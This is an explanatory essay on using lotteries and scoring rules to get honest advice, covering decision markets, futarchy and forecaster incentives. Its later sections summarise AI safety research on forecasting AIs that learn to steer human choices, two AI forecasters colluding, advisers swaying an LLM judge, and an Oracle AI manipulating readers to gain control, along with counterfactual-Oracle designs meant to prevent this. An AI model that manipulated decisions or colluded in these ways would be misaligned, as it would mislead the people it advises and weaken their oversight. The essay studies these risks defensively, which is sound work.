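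In the first three rows, the board could get most of the lottery's gain by simply letting the chief executive decide, and in the first row there is nothing to gain. The lottery is clearly better only when the money is worth considerably more. At 6.60 and above, the board does best to keep the money without asking anyone.

A promise removes pandering completely in this example only because each project has two possible values. When values can vary continuously, Che and colleagues find that the best lottery still leaves some pandering, though less than without a promise. A board that accepts every recommendation would gain by rejecting a few recommendations of the less convincing project, because it would rather keep the money. The first few rejections do very little harm because they worsen the advice only when the two projects are almost equally good.

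The lottery's advantage over delegation can be tiny. In one version of the model, the first project is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and the second anything from 0 to 1. Suppose keeping the money is worth 0.9. Without a promise, the board accepts the second project 71% of the time, and the adviser recommends it only if it is at least 1.4 times as good as the first. With the best lottery, the board accepts it about 98% of the time, and the adviser recommends it if it is at least 2% better than the first. This raises the board's average result from 1.011 to 1.021. Delegation, where the board accepts every recommendation, gives an average only about 0.0001 lower than the lottery's.

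Che and colleagues point out that handing over a decision may be easier to commit to than a lottery, since an organization can do it by contract or by giving up its alternatives. They prove that, under a condition on how the projects' values are distributed, handing over the decision is always better than listening to an adviser who panders but still has some influence. The decision maker can also get the benefit of the best lottery by appointing someone who cares about saving the money more than the adviser does but less than the decision maker does. In the example with continuous values, a manager who thought keeping the money was worth 0.84 instead of 0.9 would accept the second project 98% of the time without any promise to do so.

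In a decision market, the energy company can choose solar as rarely as it likes, because a larger payment makes up for a smaller chance. The board doesn't pay for advice, so the only reward it can offer is the chance that it accepts the recommended project. If it accepted the steady project only 10% of the time, the chief executive would recommend the risky project even when it was worth 1 and the steady one was worth 6.

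### When randomness hurts both sides

Lotteries are not always useful when the adviser has a stake in the decision and payments are impossible. Suppose a head office sets a division's budget. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and only the division knows it. The division always wants $200,000 more than that. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the budget and the amount it wants.

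Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, show that the best binding rule for this kind of problem is for the head office to let the division choose any budget up to $800,000. A division that needs less than $600,000 gets the amount it wants, and any other division gets $800,000. Earlier economists had shown that this was the best rule without lotteries. Goltsman and colleagues prove that allowing lotteries doesn't improve on it.

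The head office could use a lottery to discourage exaggeration, but the better information would never make up for the added uncertainty. With squared losses, each side's expected loss is the squared distance between the average budget and the amount it wants, plus the variance of the budget. Making the budget more uncertain for divisions that ask for more would therefore work like a fine, but it would raise the head office's expected loss by exactly as much as the division's.

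If the head office can't commit in advance to a rule, randomness becomes useful again. A mediator can hear the division's needs in confidence and recommend a budget, which the head office is free to ignore. In one of the best schemes, the mediator sometimes recommends a fixed low budget regardless of what the division said, and otherwise recommends one that rises in steps with the division's needs. This randomness limits how much the head office can infer from a recommendation, so the division is willing to reveal more. A mediator who only passed on or withheld information would add nothing, because the division could do that itself.

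The table gives the head office's average loss in this example, with budgets in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| Head office doesn't ask | 0.083 |
| Division makes a single report, no promise | 0.061 |
| Mediator recommends partly at random, no promise | 0.053 |
| Binding rule with a cap, no lottery | 0.029 |

The mediator's lottery is therefore a modest substitute for a binding promise, and a head office that can make such a promise doesn't need the lottery. If the division wanted a budget at least $500,000 larger than the one best for the head office, neither a mediator nor a binding rule would help, and the head office should set the budget at $500,000 without asking the division.

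*Stochastic mechanisms in settings without monetary transfers* (Kovác and Mylovanov, 2009) shows that, in a broader class of problems with squared losses, the best binding rule involves no randomness if the adviser's bias and information meet a certain condition. But the 2006 version of the paper gives an example in which lotteries beat every rule without randomness and get arbitrarily close to the decision maker's ideal outcome.

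The difference depends on whom a bad draw hurts. It hurts both sides equally in the budget problem, but in the boardroom the chief executive loses the whole project while the board keeps money it preferred to keep anyway, so the board gives up little by threatening rejection. The contrast is much sharper if the division's loss still grows with the square of the error but the head office's loss grows only in proportion to it. With errors measured in millions of dollars, one chance in 10,000 of a budget that is $100 million too high or too low adds 1 to the division's expected loss but only 0.01 to the head office's. One chance in a million of a $1 billion error adds the same 1 for the division and just 0.001 for the head office. In theory, the head office can therefore deter exaggeration with almost no expected loss to itself, provided the division believes that the head office would really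 set a budget that is wrong by $1 billion.

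## Would rejecting a few accepted proposals at random make decision markets reliable?

The expert who forecast solar and wind energy lied because the lie changed what the company built. A trader whose bets are too small to change the company's decision has no such reason to lie. But even honest bets can mislead a company that takes market prices as advice.

Hanson has suggested governing whole organizations with decision markets, an idea he calls futarchy. People trade one contract on how things will go if the organization adopts a proposal and another on how they will go if it doesn't. The organization chooses the option whose contract has the higher price and refunds all trades in the other contract.

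Hanson's own example is a board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive, while traders bet on the company's later share price. In a simplified version, the shares will be worth $102 if the board dismisses him. If it keeps him, they are equally likely to be worth $80 or $120, an average of $100. Traders know only these odds, so on their information the board should dismiss him. But the board knows the true value and will keep him only if it is $120. A bet on keeping him therefore counts only when the shares are worth $120, and traders will pay up to $120 for it. A bet on dismissing him trades at $102, so keeping him looks better from the prices.

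This is decision selection bias, the difference between what happens when an option is chosen and what choosing it causes. It arises when the choice depends on information that the price doesn't reflect. In 2022, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight warned in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that these markets share the problems of observational studies, such as those in which doctors give a new drug to their healthier patients.

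On Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that the problem is rare. He designed his example as a worst case, and under most other assumptions about the two share values, the prices still point to the right option. He also thinks organizations can avoid the problem by letting the market decide directly, or by allowing trades from people who know the board's reasons.

Rarity is less reassuring if the people who write proposals can create the bias on purpose. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes someone who asks an online organization for $600,000 to run an advertising campaign before it is known whether a major exchange will take part. The campaign is worth $1.2 million if the exchange joins, which has a 20% chance, and $100,000 if it doesn't, so on average it loses $280,000. But if traders expect approval only when the exchange joins,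 they will price the approval contract as if the campaign gained $600,000, and that price can get it approved. According to the post, this overstates the effect, because the campaign would then sometimes be approved without the exchange.

### What the 5% rule repairs

Hanson's remedy is to randomly reject about 5% of accepted changes. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, but accepts that estimates of what happens with one may stay biased.

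Adopting some rejected proposals at random would help with those too, but his rule excludes this because of the cost. Suppose that out of every eleven proposals, a board accepts one worth $100,000 and rejects ten that would lose $200,000 each. Randomly rejecting 5% of accepted proposals would cost the board an average of $5,000 per eleven proposals, while randomly adopting 5% of the rejected ones would cost another $100,000. The argument assumes that doing nothing is safe, but a government that rejects a bank bailout may do as much damage as one that adopts a bad reform.

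The rule does little for the chief executive's price. The board wants to dismiss him half the time, and the 5% rule makes it keep him in one-twentieth of those cases, when the shares are worth only $80. The average value of the shares when he stays is then

(0.5 × 120 + 0.025 × 80) / 0.525 ≈ $118.

The unbiased figure is $100, but the price falls only from $120 to $118 because the board's deliberate decisions to keep him far outnumber the random ones.

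The rule works much better when traders are already almost sure of the decision. Suppose they are 99% sure that the board wants to dismiss him. Their best estimate of the shares' value if he stays is then $80.40. Without random rejections, the contract on keeping him would trade at $120, because it counts only if he stays, and the board would keep him only if it had good news about him. With the 5% rule, it would trade at about $87. Hanson may have this situation in mind, because one option will often be a clear favorite by the time trading closes if market prices determine the decision.

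A reader of Overcoming Bias asked whether the contracts should count only when the decision was random. Hanson had suggested something similar in 2006. An organization would roll two dice and, if both showed a 1, flip a coin to decide whether to change its policy. It would take advice only from the prices of contracts tied to a double 1, which comes up once in 36 rolls on average.

Limiting the contracts in this way wouldn't fully fix the 5% rule. The random rejections all come from cases where the board wanted to dismiss the chief executive, so the contract on keeping him would trade at $80. Comparing that with $102 shows that dismissal helps when the board chooses it, but doesn't show whether it would help on average. To learn that, the board would sometimes have to dismiss a chief executive it wanted to keep.

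### The coin that traders overpriced

In 2025 Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money prediction site Manifold, turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a real market. Traders could bet on two coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B was a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organizer would reveal which side coin B always landed on 24 hours before trading closed, then toss whichever coin had the higher price. Contracts on that coin would pay $1 for heads and nothing for tails, and everyone who had bet on the other coin would get their money back.

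Coin A was the better bet on what everyone knew at the start, but traders pushed coin B to about $0.90. To see why, let h be the chance that the organizer tosses coin B if it always lands heads, and t the chance if it always lands tails. A trader who pays x for a contract breaks even when

0.59h(1 − x) = 0.41tx, or x = 0.59h / (0.59h + 0.41t).

If the reveal works as planned, h is 1 and t is 0, so the contract is worth $1 because a buyer either wins or gets a refund. The price equals the true 59% chance only if h and t are equal, that is, if the coin's nature doesn't affect whether the organizer tosses it. A price of $0.90 is consistent with t being about 16% of h, as if traders saw some risk that the market would choose the wrong coin.

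Dynomight saw the result as vindication, because everyone knew that coin A was more likely to land heads and still bid far more for coin B. Dynomight also acknowledged that the prices were right by the time the market closed. The procedure chose well, since waiting for the reveal gave an 84% chance of heads, compared with 60% for coin A alone. The early prices would have misled only someone who acted before the reveal.

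Dynomight therefore proposed a harder case with no fixed closing date. Each day the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the organizer closes the market and immediately tosses its favorite. If it is 2, the organizer reveals coin B's nature. Otherwise nothing happens. The decision comes before the reveal half the time, so h is 1 and t is 1/2, and coin B is worth about $0.74. If the decision comes first, the organizer therefore tosses the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but by the same formula coin B would be the market's favorite even if its chance of heads were just 43%.

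Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that prices are badly biased in both cases. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price and then affects the decision. He advises organizations to announce a decision just before making it, so that nothing new can come out in between. An organization that doesn't know when it will have to decide can open a market just before each possible moment, with "wait" as a third option alongside the two coins.

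This explanation fits both coin markets, but the fix is harder to apply outside them. The board would have to tell traders everything it knew about the chief executive. Traders also learn from each other, so someone who thinks a proposal is probably bad may still bid high early on, expecting better-informed traders to push the price down and trigger a refund if it is bad.

### Changing the decision or changing the contract

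Suppose the organizer of the first coin market had picked between the two coins at random, with equal odds, 5% of the time. The organizer would then toss coin B 97.5% of the time if it always landed heads and 2.5% of the time if it always landed tails. Coin B's fair price would fall only from $1 to $0.98.

| Share of choices made by a fair flip | Fair price of coin B |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | $1.00 |
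| 5% | $0.98 |
| 20% | $0.93 |
| 50% | $0.81 |
| 98% | $0.60 |
| 100% | $0.59 |

To bring coin B's price down to coin A's, the organizer would have to ignore the market about 98% of the time. Hanson's one-sided rule does no better. If the proposal is to toss coin B, random rejections never cause anyone to toss an all-tails coin, so coin B's price stays at $1. If the proposal is to toss coin A, coin B's price falls only to $0.97.

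The contract itself has to change, as it does in a scheme of Dynomight's quoted in the comments on *no futarchy doesn't have this edt flaw*. The decision maker rolls a 20-sided die after trading ends. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision maker chooses freely, using the prices as a guide. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and the decision maker decides by coin flip. Coin B's nature then has no effect on whether a bet on it counts, so h equals t and the price is $0.59.

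Dividing payments by the probability of the chosen option also gives $0.59. This method keeps experts honest when every option has some chance of being chosen, but it works only if everyone can verify the probabilities, including how the decision maker's private information affected them. A board with confidential reasons can't prove what its probabilities were, whereas with the die, traders need to trust only the roll and the flip.

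Randomizing also costs the decision maker little. If one option is worth $1 million more than the other, flipping a coin 5% of the time loses $25,000 on average. The post with "evidential decision theory" (judging an option by what choosing it is evidence of) in its title suggests randomizing only 0.1% of the time, which would lose $500 on average. One of its readers adds that a terrible option can get a smaller chance in the draw, as long as that chance doesn't depend on the prices.

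### Who would bet on something that hardly ever counts?

Suppose coin B trades at $0.50 under the die scheme, and a trader who knows it is worth $0.59 considers buying 1,000 contracts for $500. She would gain $90 on average if the bets stood, but they stand only if the die shows a 20 and the flip picks coin B, a 2.5% chance. Her expected gain is therefore $2.25. If the trade would lock up her money for three months when it could earn 4% a year, she would give up $5 in interest, so she has no financial reason to correct the price. If only 0.1% of decisions were random, her expected gain would be less than five cents.

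Rolling the die sooner helps. If trading lasts a week, she gives up only about 38 cents while she waits for the roll, and correcting the price becomes worthwhile at 5%, though still not at 0.1%.

*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a forecasting project with a similar problem. The project, funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, aimed to predict which findings in about 3,000 social science papers would hold up if researchers repeated the work, but only about 250 would be tested. Traders who guessed which ones might have neglected the rest, so the proposed design gives every study a chance of selection, such as a flat 5%, and multiplies the payoffs to match. Results also took a year to arrive, so the team added monthly prizes for surveys, using a score it could calculate without the results, and participation rose. There was no comparison group, but rare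 and distant payoffs don't seem to have been enough to keep people interested.

Running many markets together would free up most of the capital. If an organization runs 1,000 markets and announces that exactly one, chosen at random, will count, a trader can pledge the same $500 in all of them because she will need it only once. Reusing the money doesn't pay for her time studying each question, so the organization must also offer larger rewards. According to *no futarchy doesn't have this edt flaw*, an organization that would normally spend $10,000 to attract traders could offer $10 million in a market with a 0.1% chance of counting. An insurer with many such clients could cover the $10 million for about $10,010. Readers objected that the insurer would still have to keep money available and that traders would want extra pay for the risk.

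In a related proposal, "lottery collateral", a provider sells claims that pay out only if the random draw makes a bet count. Our trader could buy $500 of these claims for $12.50 and use them to back her 1,000 contracts. Her expected gain is still $2.25, but three months' interest now costs her about 12 cents instead of $5. The provider doesn't have to worry that buyers know more than it does, because nobody can predict the draw. It can also use one reserve to back claims on different markets, if those claims never pay out together.

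Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) had already worked out much of the mathematics in *Securities Based Decision Markets*. In their design, traders get no refund when the organization chooses another option, but a winning contract pays $1 divided by the probability of choosing the option it covers. At 2.5% this is $40. The trader could spend her $12.50 on 25 contracts and collect $1,000 if the bet counted and the coin landed heads, as before. She can't lose more than she paid, but the organization can't know in advance the most it could lose. Insurers could take over this risk, but they would in effect be selling a lottery and would probably charge for it.

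### Buying a price that seldom has to be paid for

Cheap bets also help anyone who wants to distort the price. Suppose a city uses a market to help choose which of two firms should build a bridge. It makes 1% of these decisions by coin flip, and bets count only then. In the other 99%, it picks the firm with the higher market price 80% of the time. The worse firm has plenty of money to bet and would earn $1 million from the job.

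If the firm keeps its price above its rival's, its chance of winning the job in the usual way rises from 19.8% to 79.2%, which is worth $594,000 to it. Bets on the firm count only if the coin flip picks it, which has a 0.5% chance. It could therefore afford to lose up to

$594,000 / 0.005 ≈ $119 million

in that rare case, or 119 times what it would earn from the bridge. Critics have put the figure at about 160 times, but that treats the whole 79.2% as a gain from manipulation, although the firm would sometimes have won anyway. If bets on the firm counted every time it got the job, its limit would be about $750,000.

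Defenders reply that other traders can win whatever the firm loses and can bet more when bets seldom count. This is true if these traders can get lottery collateral, since claims worth $119 million would cost them about $594,000. Otherwise, they have to lock up enough money to match the firm's bets, with only a tiny chance of profit, and the richer side will probably set the price. Letting everyone bet without collateral would be worse, because a manipulator could move the price for nothing and default if the bet counted.

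Random decisions also can't help when prices are accurate but someone has manipulated the options. In an example from *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a firm asks an organization for $500,000 for services worth $100,000 and threatens to withdraw its support if the organization refuses. Traders expect the organization's tokens to be worth $0.99 if it pays and $0.965 if it doesn't, so the market recommends paying. If the threat is credible, these prices are accurate, and contracts that count only for decisions made at random would lead to the same recommendation. The post concludes that such markets need human reviewers who can refuse proposals backed by threats.

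### Betting on tomorrow's price

In January 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander suggested a way to remove the bias without random decisions. His column *Mantic Monday* considers markets on US economic growth if each party wins an election. Suppose there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the vote. Growth would be 3 points higher under the Democrats with or without oil, but a discovery would increase growth under both parties and raise the Republicans' chance of winning from 50% to 90%.

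| | Growth if Democrats win | Growth if Republicans win | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary contracts today | 5.3% | 3.9% | 1.4 points |
| Bets on the election-eve prices | 6.25% | 3.25% | 3 points |

Ordinary contracts understate the Democrats' advantage because a Republican win is a sign of oil. Alexander would add a second set of markets, in which people bet on what the first set's prices will be the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether there is oil, so those prices will reflect only the parties' effects, and today's bets will average them over the cases with and without oil. The second set also settles on a known date whoever wins, so traders don't face a long wait for a small chance of a payoff.

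Alexander notes that the method fails if prices on the eve of the election don't yet reflect something that affects the vote. For example, voters might each know privately that business is good before any statistics show it. A board that knows more than traders about its chief executive poses the same problem.

The price of a losing coin can also stay wrong after the reveal. An all-tails coin B should then trade at zero, but the organizer won't toss it as long as its price stays below coin A's $0.60, so everyone who bets on it will get a refund and nobody profits by selling it down to zero. If its price stayed at $0.50, a bet today on coin B's final price would be worth about $0.80, still well above coin A's price. A small chance that the organizer will toss the losing coin anyway would give traders a reason to correct the error.

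## Can honest advice be had without sometimes choosing the worse option?

The energy company sometimes had to build the worse plant because it had no other way to test its experts' claims about that plant. It can avoid this by asking the experts for less, or by testing their claims against something other than the plant's profits.

### Selling the expert shares

The simplest approach is to ask one expert which plant to build, build it, and pay the expert a share of the profit. The expert then wants what the company wants. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that the company can learn a little more if it sells the shares instead of giving them away.

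Suppose again that wind has a 2/5 chance of making a profit and solar a 1/3 chance, and that only the expert knows this. The company offers 100 shares in whichever plant the expert recommends. Each share pays $1,000 if the plant makes a profit and nothing otherwise. The first costs $10, the second $20, and so on up to $1,000 for the last.

| Expert recommends | Value of a share | Shares the expert buys | Total price | Expert's expected gain |
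| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wind | $400 | 40 | $8,200 | $7,800 |
| Solar | $333 | 33 | $5,610 | $5,390 |

The expert recommends wind and stops buying when the next share would cost more than it is worth. The company can infer from the 40 shares that wind has about a 40% chance. The prices must be the same whichever plant the expert recommends, or the expert would favor the plant with cheaper shares.

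The company learns nothing about solar except that the expert doesn't think it is better. Even about wind, it can learn only the expected value. That is enough when a plant either makes a fixed profit or doesn't, but a plant certain to earn $5 million has the same expected value as one equally likely to earn nothing or $10 million. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, except in special cases, any payment scheme that strictly rewards the expert for correctly distinguishing between these two also gives some experts a reason to recommend a worse plant.

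A reward for accuracy favors options that are easy to forecast. Under the quadratic rule, an expert earns 1/4 on average for an honest forecast about a plant with four equally likely results, but 1 for an honest forecast about a plant that is certain to fail. The expert would therefore recommend the plant that is certain to fail.

The company can give shares to each of several experts, but it can't let anyone sell short, because a short seller gains when the plant fails. It also can't pay experts according to how far they move the forecast, which is an attractive feature of markets. If two findings would lead an expert to expect the same value from the company's choice, both have to earn the same, even if one changes the decision and the other changes nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying experts in advance for what their information is likely to be worth. Their results cover schemes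 that have to work whatever the experts might know, so a company that knows more about its experts can sometimes do better.

### Two forecasters in competition

Some researchers hope to make very capable AI systems safer by having them only forecast the effects of decisions, while people decide. But a system trained to forecast accurately could learn to steer people toward options with predictable results. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) looks for a way to prevent this without random choice. Random choice raises the problem of commitment, and training that relies on very rare draws also needs an enormous amount of data.

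Hudson is also wary of rewarding an AI according to how well things turn out. Someone must specify what counts as a good result, and the method can fail if the result changes what people want or whether they can report it honestly. The first objection seems weaker than the second, since people can wait and judge only the result that happens.

Hudson's solution is to ask two forecasters about every option and give each its own score minus the other's. A lone forecaster scored by the quadratic rule would prefer solar, because it expects 0.56 from solar and 0.52 from wind. With an equally honest rival, it expects a net score of zero from either, so it has no reason to care which one the company builds.

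The company also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, it believes the more optimistic forecast for each option and picks the option that then looks best. The table shows the results of various lies if both forecasters know the true chances.

| Lie | Company builds | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One says wind has no chance | wind | the liar expects to lose 0.32 |
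| Both say wind has no chance | solar | either could gain 0.32 by telling the truth |
| One says solar has a 1/2 chance | solar | the liar expects to lose 0.06 |
| Both say solar has a 1/2 chance | solar | either could gain 0.06 by telling the truth |

None of these lies can last. In every equilibrium, the company builds wind and both forecasters honestly reveal its whole range of possible results. An expert who holds shares has no strict reason to reveal that whole range.

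In this example, forecasts for solar can still be wrong, but they have to lie between about 0.27 and 0.40. If one forecaster said that solar had no chance, the other could claim that its chance was 0.41, just enough to get it built, and would win because 0.41 is much closer to the truth.

A company that believes the more optimistic of two forecasters ignores half of the advice whenever they disagree. Hudson proves that the company can average their forecasts instead if its preferences satisfy the independence axiom. With three or more forecasters, one honest forecaster can't always outweigh the rest, so the proof requires either that groups of forecasters can change their reports together or that the company sometimes leaves one out at random. Another theorem shows that any scheme of this kind that treats forecasters and outcomes symmetrically must be zero-sum. Developers therefore can't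 expect ordinary training for accuracy to produce honesty about decisions by accident.

The method also works with a long list of options. The company can split the list in half, ask of each half what will happen if it goes on to choose from that half, and repeat the process with the better one. A list of 1,000 options would take about ten rounds.

All of this assumes that the forecasters know the same things. Suppose one knows both true chances, while the other is right about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 0.1. The better-informed forecaster expects to gain nothing if the company builds wind, but can get solar built by claiming its chance is 0.41, and then expects to gain about 0.10. The company ends up with the worse plant because one of its advisers misjudged solar's chance.

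Using two copies of the same AI model makes such gaps less likely, but it may make collusion easier. The two scores always add up to zero, so the forecasters can't increase their total score by colluding. But if both want the company to build solar for some other reason, they can agree to say wind has no chance, and neither loses anything. Each could gain 0.32 by breaking the agreement, but this incentive protects the company only if the forecasters care enough about their scores and don't trust each other.

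Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision maker. Networks trained without competition became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but less accurate about actions in general, because they had learned to influence the choice. The decision maker's results soon stopped improving. When networks competed in zero-sum training, both accuracy and results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced the influence of networks that had already learned to affect the choice. When the two competing forecasts differed slightly, zero-sum training reduced this influence faster than training in which forecasts couldn't affect the choice.

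However, the simulated decision maker chose partly at random, favoring actions that looked better. The experiments therefore support zero-sum scoring but don't test whether it makes random choice unnecessary.

### Forecasting something the company will see anyway

The one useful exception to Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem is that a company can also pay for honest forecasts of evidence it will see whatever it decides. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) build a method on such evidence, which they call a proxy.

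Suppose a wind plant is equally likely to be good or bad. A site test comes out favorable two times in three if the plant is good and one time in three if it is bad. The company runs a test and keeps the result secret. An expert runs an independent test, which is favorable, and concludes that the plant has a 2/3 chance of being good. The chance that the company's own test was favorable is then

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

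The company pays the expert for forecasting the result of the company's own test, so the expert does best by reporting a 5/9 chance that it will be favorable. From this report the company can infer that the expert's test was favorable. It then puts the plant's chance of being good at 80% if its own test was favorable too, and at 50% if not. It can build whichever plant looks best, because its choice doesn't affect the expert's pay.

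Experts have less incentive to report honestly on the proxy than on the plant's success. An honest report on the proxy gains the expert only 2(5/9 − 1/2)², or about 0.006, over reporting 1/2. An honest forecast of whether the plant is good would gain 0.056, so the company has to make its payments nine times as large to give the same incentive. Experts also have no reason to mention anything unrelated to the proxy. If an expert knows that local opposition will delay the plant, but the company tested only wind speeds, the company won't hear about the delay.

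The method replaces the promise to obey a lottery with a promise to report the test result honestly. The company could save money by lying about its own result after seeing the forecasts. Publishing a hash of the result beforehand would prevent the company from changing it later, but wouldn't prove that the original result was true.

A company with no evidence of its own can recruit one expert as an adviser, pay that person a share of the profit, and ask the other experts to forecast what the adviser saw. It can also compare two experts' reports over many similar tasks, rewarding them for agreeing but penalizing agreement they could reach without examining the tasks. Both methods use experts' information in place of the company's missing evidence, so the company has to keep the people who supply that information from colluding with those who forecast it.

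Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the basic version with three artificial agents. After about 5 million rounds of learning, the company's decisions were as good as those of a statistical model with all the information. This shows that the agents could learn to cooperate through their forecasts, but a company that makes one such decision a year will have to rely on the theory. The simulated company also chose partly at random while it was learning to use the forecasts. A company that already knew how to interpret them could skip the random choices.

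### Paying an expert who has a favorite

The experts discussed so far care only about their pay. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster about the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if the mayor rents it.

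Suppose the kickback is $50. The mayor can pay the forecaster by an ordinary scoring rule and add $50 whenever she chooses the park. The forecaster then gets $50 plus the score either way and has no reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier calls this a compensation rule and proves that every rule that keeps such an expert honest has the basic form of a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision.

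The mayor could save money by deducting $50 when she rents the hall instead of adding $50 when she doesn't. But a forecaster who expected her to rent it anyway might refuse to forecast. To guarantee a forecast, she has to leave the forecaster at least as well off as the forecaster's favorite decision would. This costs the most when their interests conflict, so Boutilier recommends choosing experts who want much the same as the decision maker or who have little at stake.

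The mayor also has to know the size of the kickback. Suppose it is really $70, so the forecaster still gains $20 if the mayor rents the hall. The mayor rents it if the reported chance of rain is at least 40%, and pays the forecaster $1,000 times the quadratic score. A forecaster who reports 40% when the true chance is lower by d loses 2,000d², which is less than $20 if d is less than 0.1. The forecaster will therefore lie when the true chance is between 30% and 40%. These lies do limited damage, because near 40% the park and the hall are almost equally good for the mayor. If she made the payments for accuracy four times as large, the forecaster would lie only when the true chance is between 35% and 40%.

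Compensation wouldn't solve the energy company's original problem, because the company never sees the profits of a plant it didn't build. The mayor, by contrast, finds out whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony. If the company's expert also had a favorite plant, the company would need to compensate the expert in addition to using one of the other methods.

### Who writes the answer key?

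Language models now handle some paid advice from start to finish. One model may read the advisers' reports, choose an option, later judge whether the advice was good and set each adviser's pay. An adviser could then write a report that influences the verdict on the advice as well as the decision. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes "settlement factorization", which requires each adviser's pay to depend on a verdict that their report can influence only through the decision.

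In this framework, random choice, compensation, proxies and zero-sum scores are interchangeable ways to give advisers a reason to be honest. Factorization then protects that reason when the report might sway the judge. Suppose an adviser's pay ranges from $0 to $1,000, and the actual judge's chance of reaching any given verdict can differ by up to 5 percentage points from an ideal judge's. The judge might then underpay an honest report by $50 and overpay a dishonest one by $50. Della Penna proves that these errors are the worst case, so advisers stay honest if an ideal judge would make honesty worth over $100 more to them than any lie.

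Larger payments can outweigh an adviser's private interest in the decision, but they can't make up for a judge who is too easily swayed, because doubling every payment doubles both the reward for honesty and the gain from swaying the judge. Random audits reduce that gain. If the company gets an independent verdict on a randomly chosen half of the reports, the $100 gain from swaying the judge falls to $50. The company still uses a lottery, but only to choose which reports to audit, so it never has to build the worse plant.

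Each of the methods can fill the same place in the system, but they reveal different things and depend on different assumptions.

| Method | What an honest expert reveals | What the company needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery over all options | the prospects of every option | a believable promise to take the worse one sometimes |
| Shares | the best option and its expected value | a result it can put a value on |
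| Zero-sum scores | the best option and its range of results | two equally informed forecasters who don't collude |
| Proxy | whatever helps to predict the proxy | independent evidence, honestly reported |
| Compensation | the chance of an event it will see anyway | knowledge of what the expert wants |

### An AI whose answers sometimes go unread

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts even when nobody is choosing from a list of options. If investors trust an AI that predicts high profits for a company, their money may make the prediction come true. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worry that an Oracle, a powerful AI restricted to answering questions, could use its answers to manipulate people, perhaps into giving it more control.

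The "counterfactual Oracle", a design for an AI that answers questions, relies on a lottery. On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits to see what happens and rewards the AI for accuracy. On all other occasions, people give the AI a reward of zero, switch it off and then read what it wrote. The AI can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it has nothing to gain from influencing readers. Its best answer is an accurate forecast of what will happen if nobody sees the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) traces what affects the AI's reward and also finds no incentive to influence readers, because nothing that happens after people read an answer affects the reward.

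Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would earn 6 when nobody reads a forecast, an AI rewarded for accurate published forecasts could predict 10.5, which would come true because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual Oracle predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 once people read the forecast. A small neural network trained as a counterfactual Oracle learned to forecast unread cases almost perfectly, but its published forecasts stayed wrong.

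This makes the design better suited to warnings than to ordinary forecasts. A health ministry that asks how many people a new virus will infect wants to know what would happen if it weren't warned, so that it can act to prevent that outcome. But the ministry can't use the design to learn how well its response will work.

Under this lottery, the ministry sometimes has to do without advice. If a forecast is worth $100,000 on average and the ministry leaves 1% of them unread, it loses an average of $1,000 per forecast. Leaving fewer unread would reduce that loss, but the AI learns only from unread answers. At 1%, it already gets feedback on only one question in a hundred, and a smaller share would give it even less.

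The ministry also has to keep its promise not to read the forecast, which would be hardest in a serious epidemic. It can't ask a second AI the same question either. If the first AI expected that, it would forecast what happens when the ministry acts on the second AI's answer, not what happens without a warning.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the world model that the AI uses for planning. People can read every real answer, so they lose no information and don't have to keep a promise to leave some answers unread. But the AI's forecasts then depend on how well the model represents a world in which nobody reads them, and there are no real unread answers to check the model against.

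### Where random choice is still necessary

A company that only wants to make the best choice, and can measure the result, can sell shares to its expert and doesn't need a lottery. It has a stronger reason to randomize if it also wants honest forecasts for the options it turns down, perhaps because it will face the same choice next year. To make honesty about every option strictly the best strategy for a single expert, the company generally has to give each option some chance of being chosen. Hudson proves that with two equally informed forecasters, the company can limit the draw to options it would be willing to take if it knew the truth. Both forecasters will then be honest about all of those options. If a third type of plant might poison the water supply, the company can leave it out of the draw.

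Hudson also describes a rule that makes two forecasters honest about everything without a lottery. If they disagree about any options, the company picks one of those. But this requires the forecasters to know the exact probabilities. With even slight errors, the company would be choosing based on noise.

If a funder asks an AI which research project is most likely to succeed and funds only that one, the funder can't tell whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a randomly chosen project and rewarding the AI for the difference between the two projects' results. The funder can still back the recommended project, but it has to pay for a second one as well.

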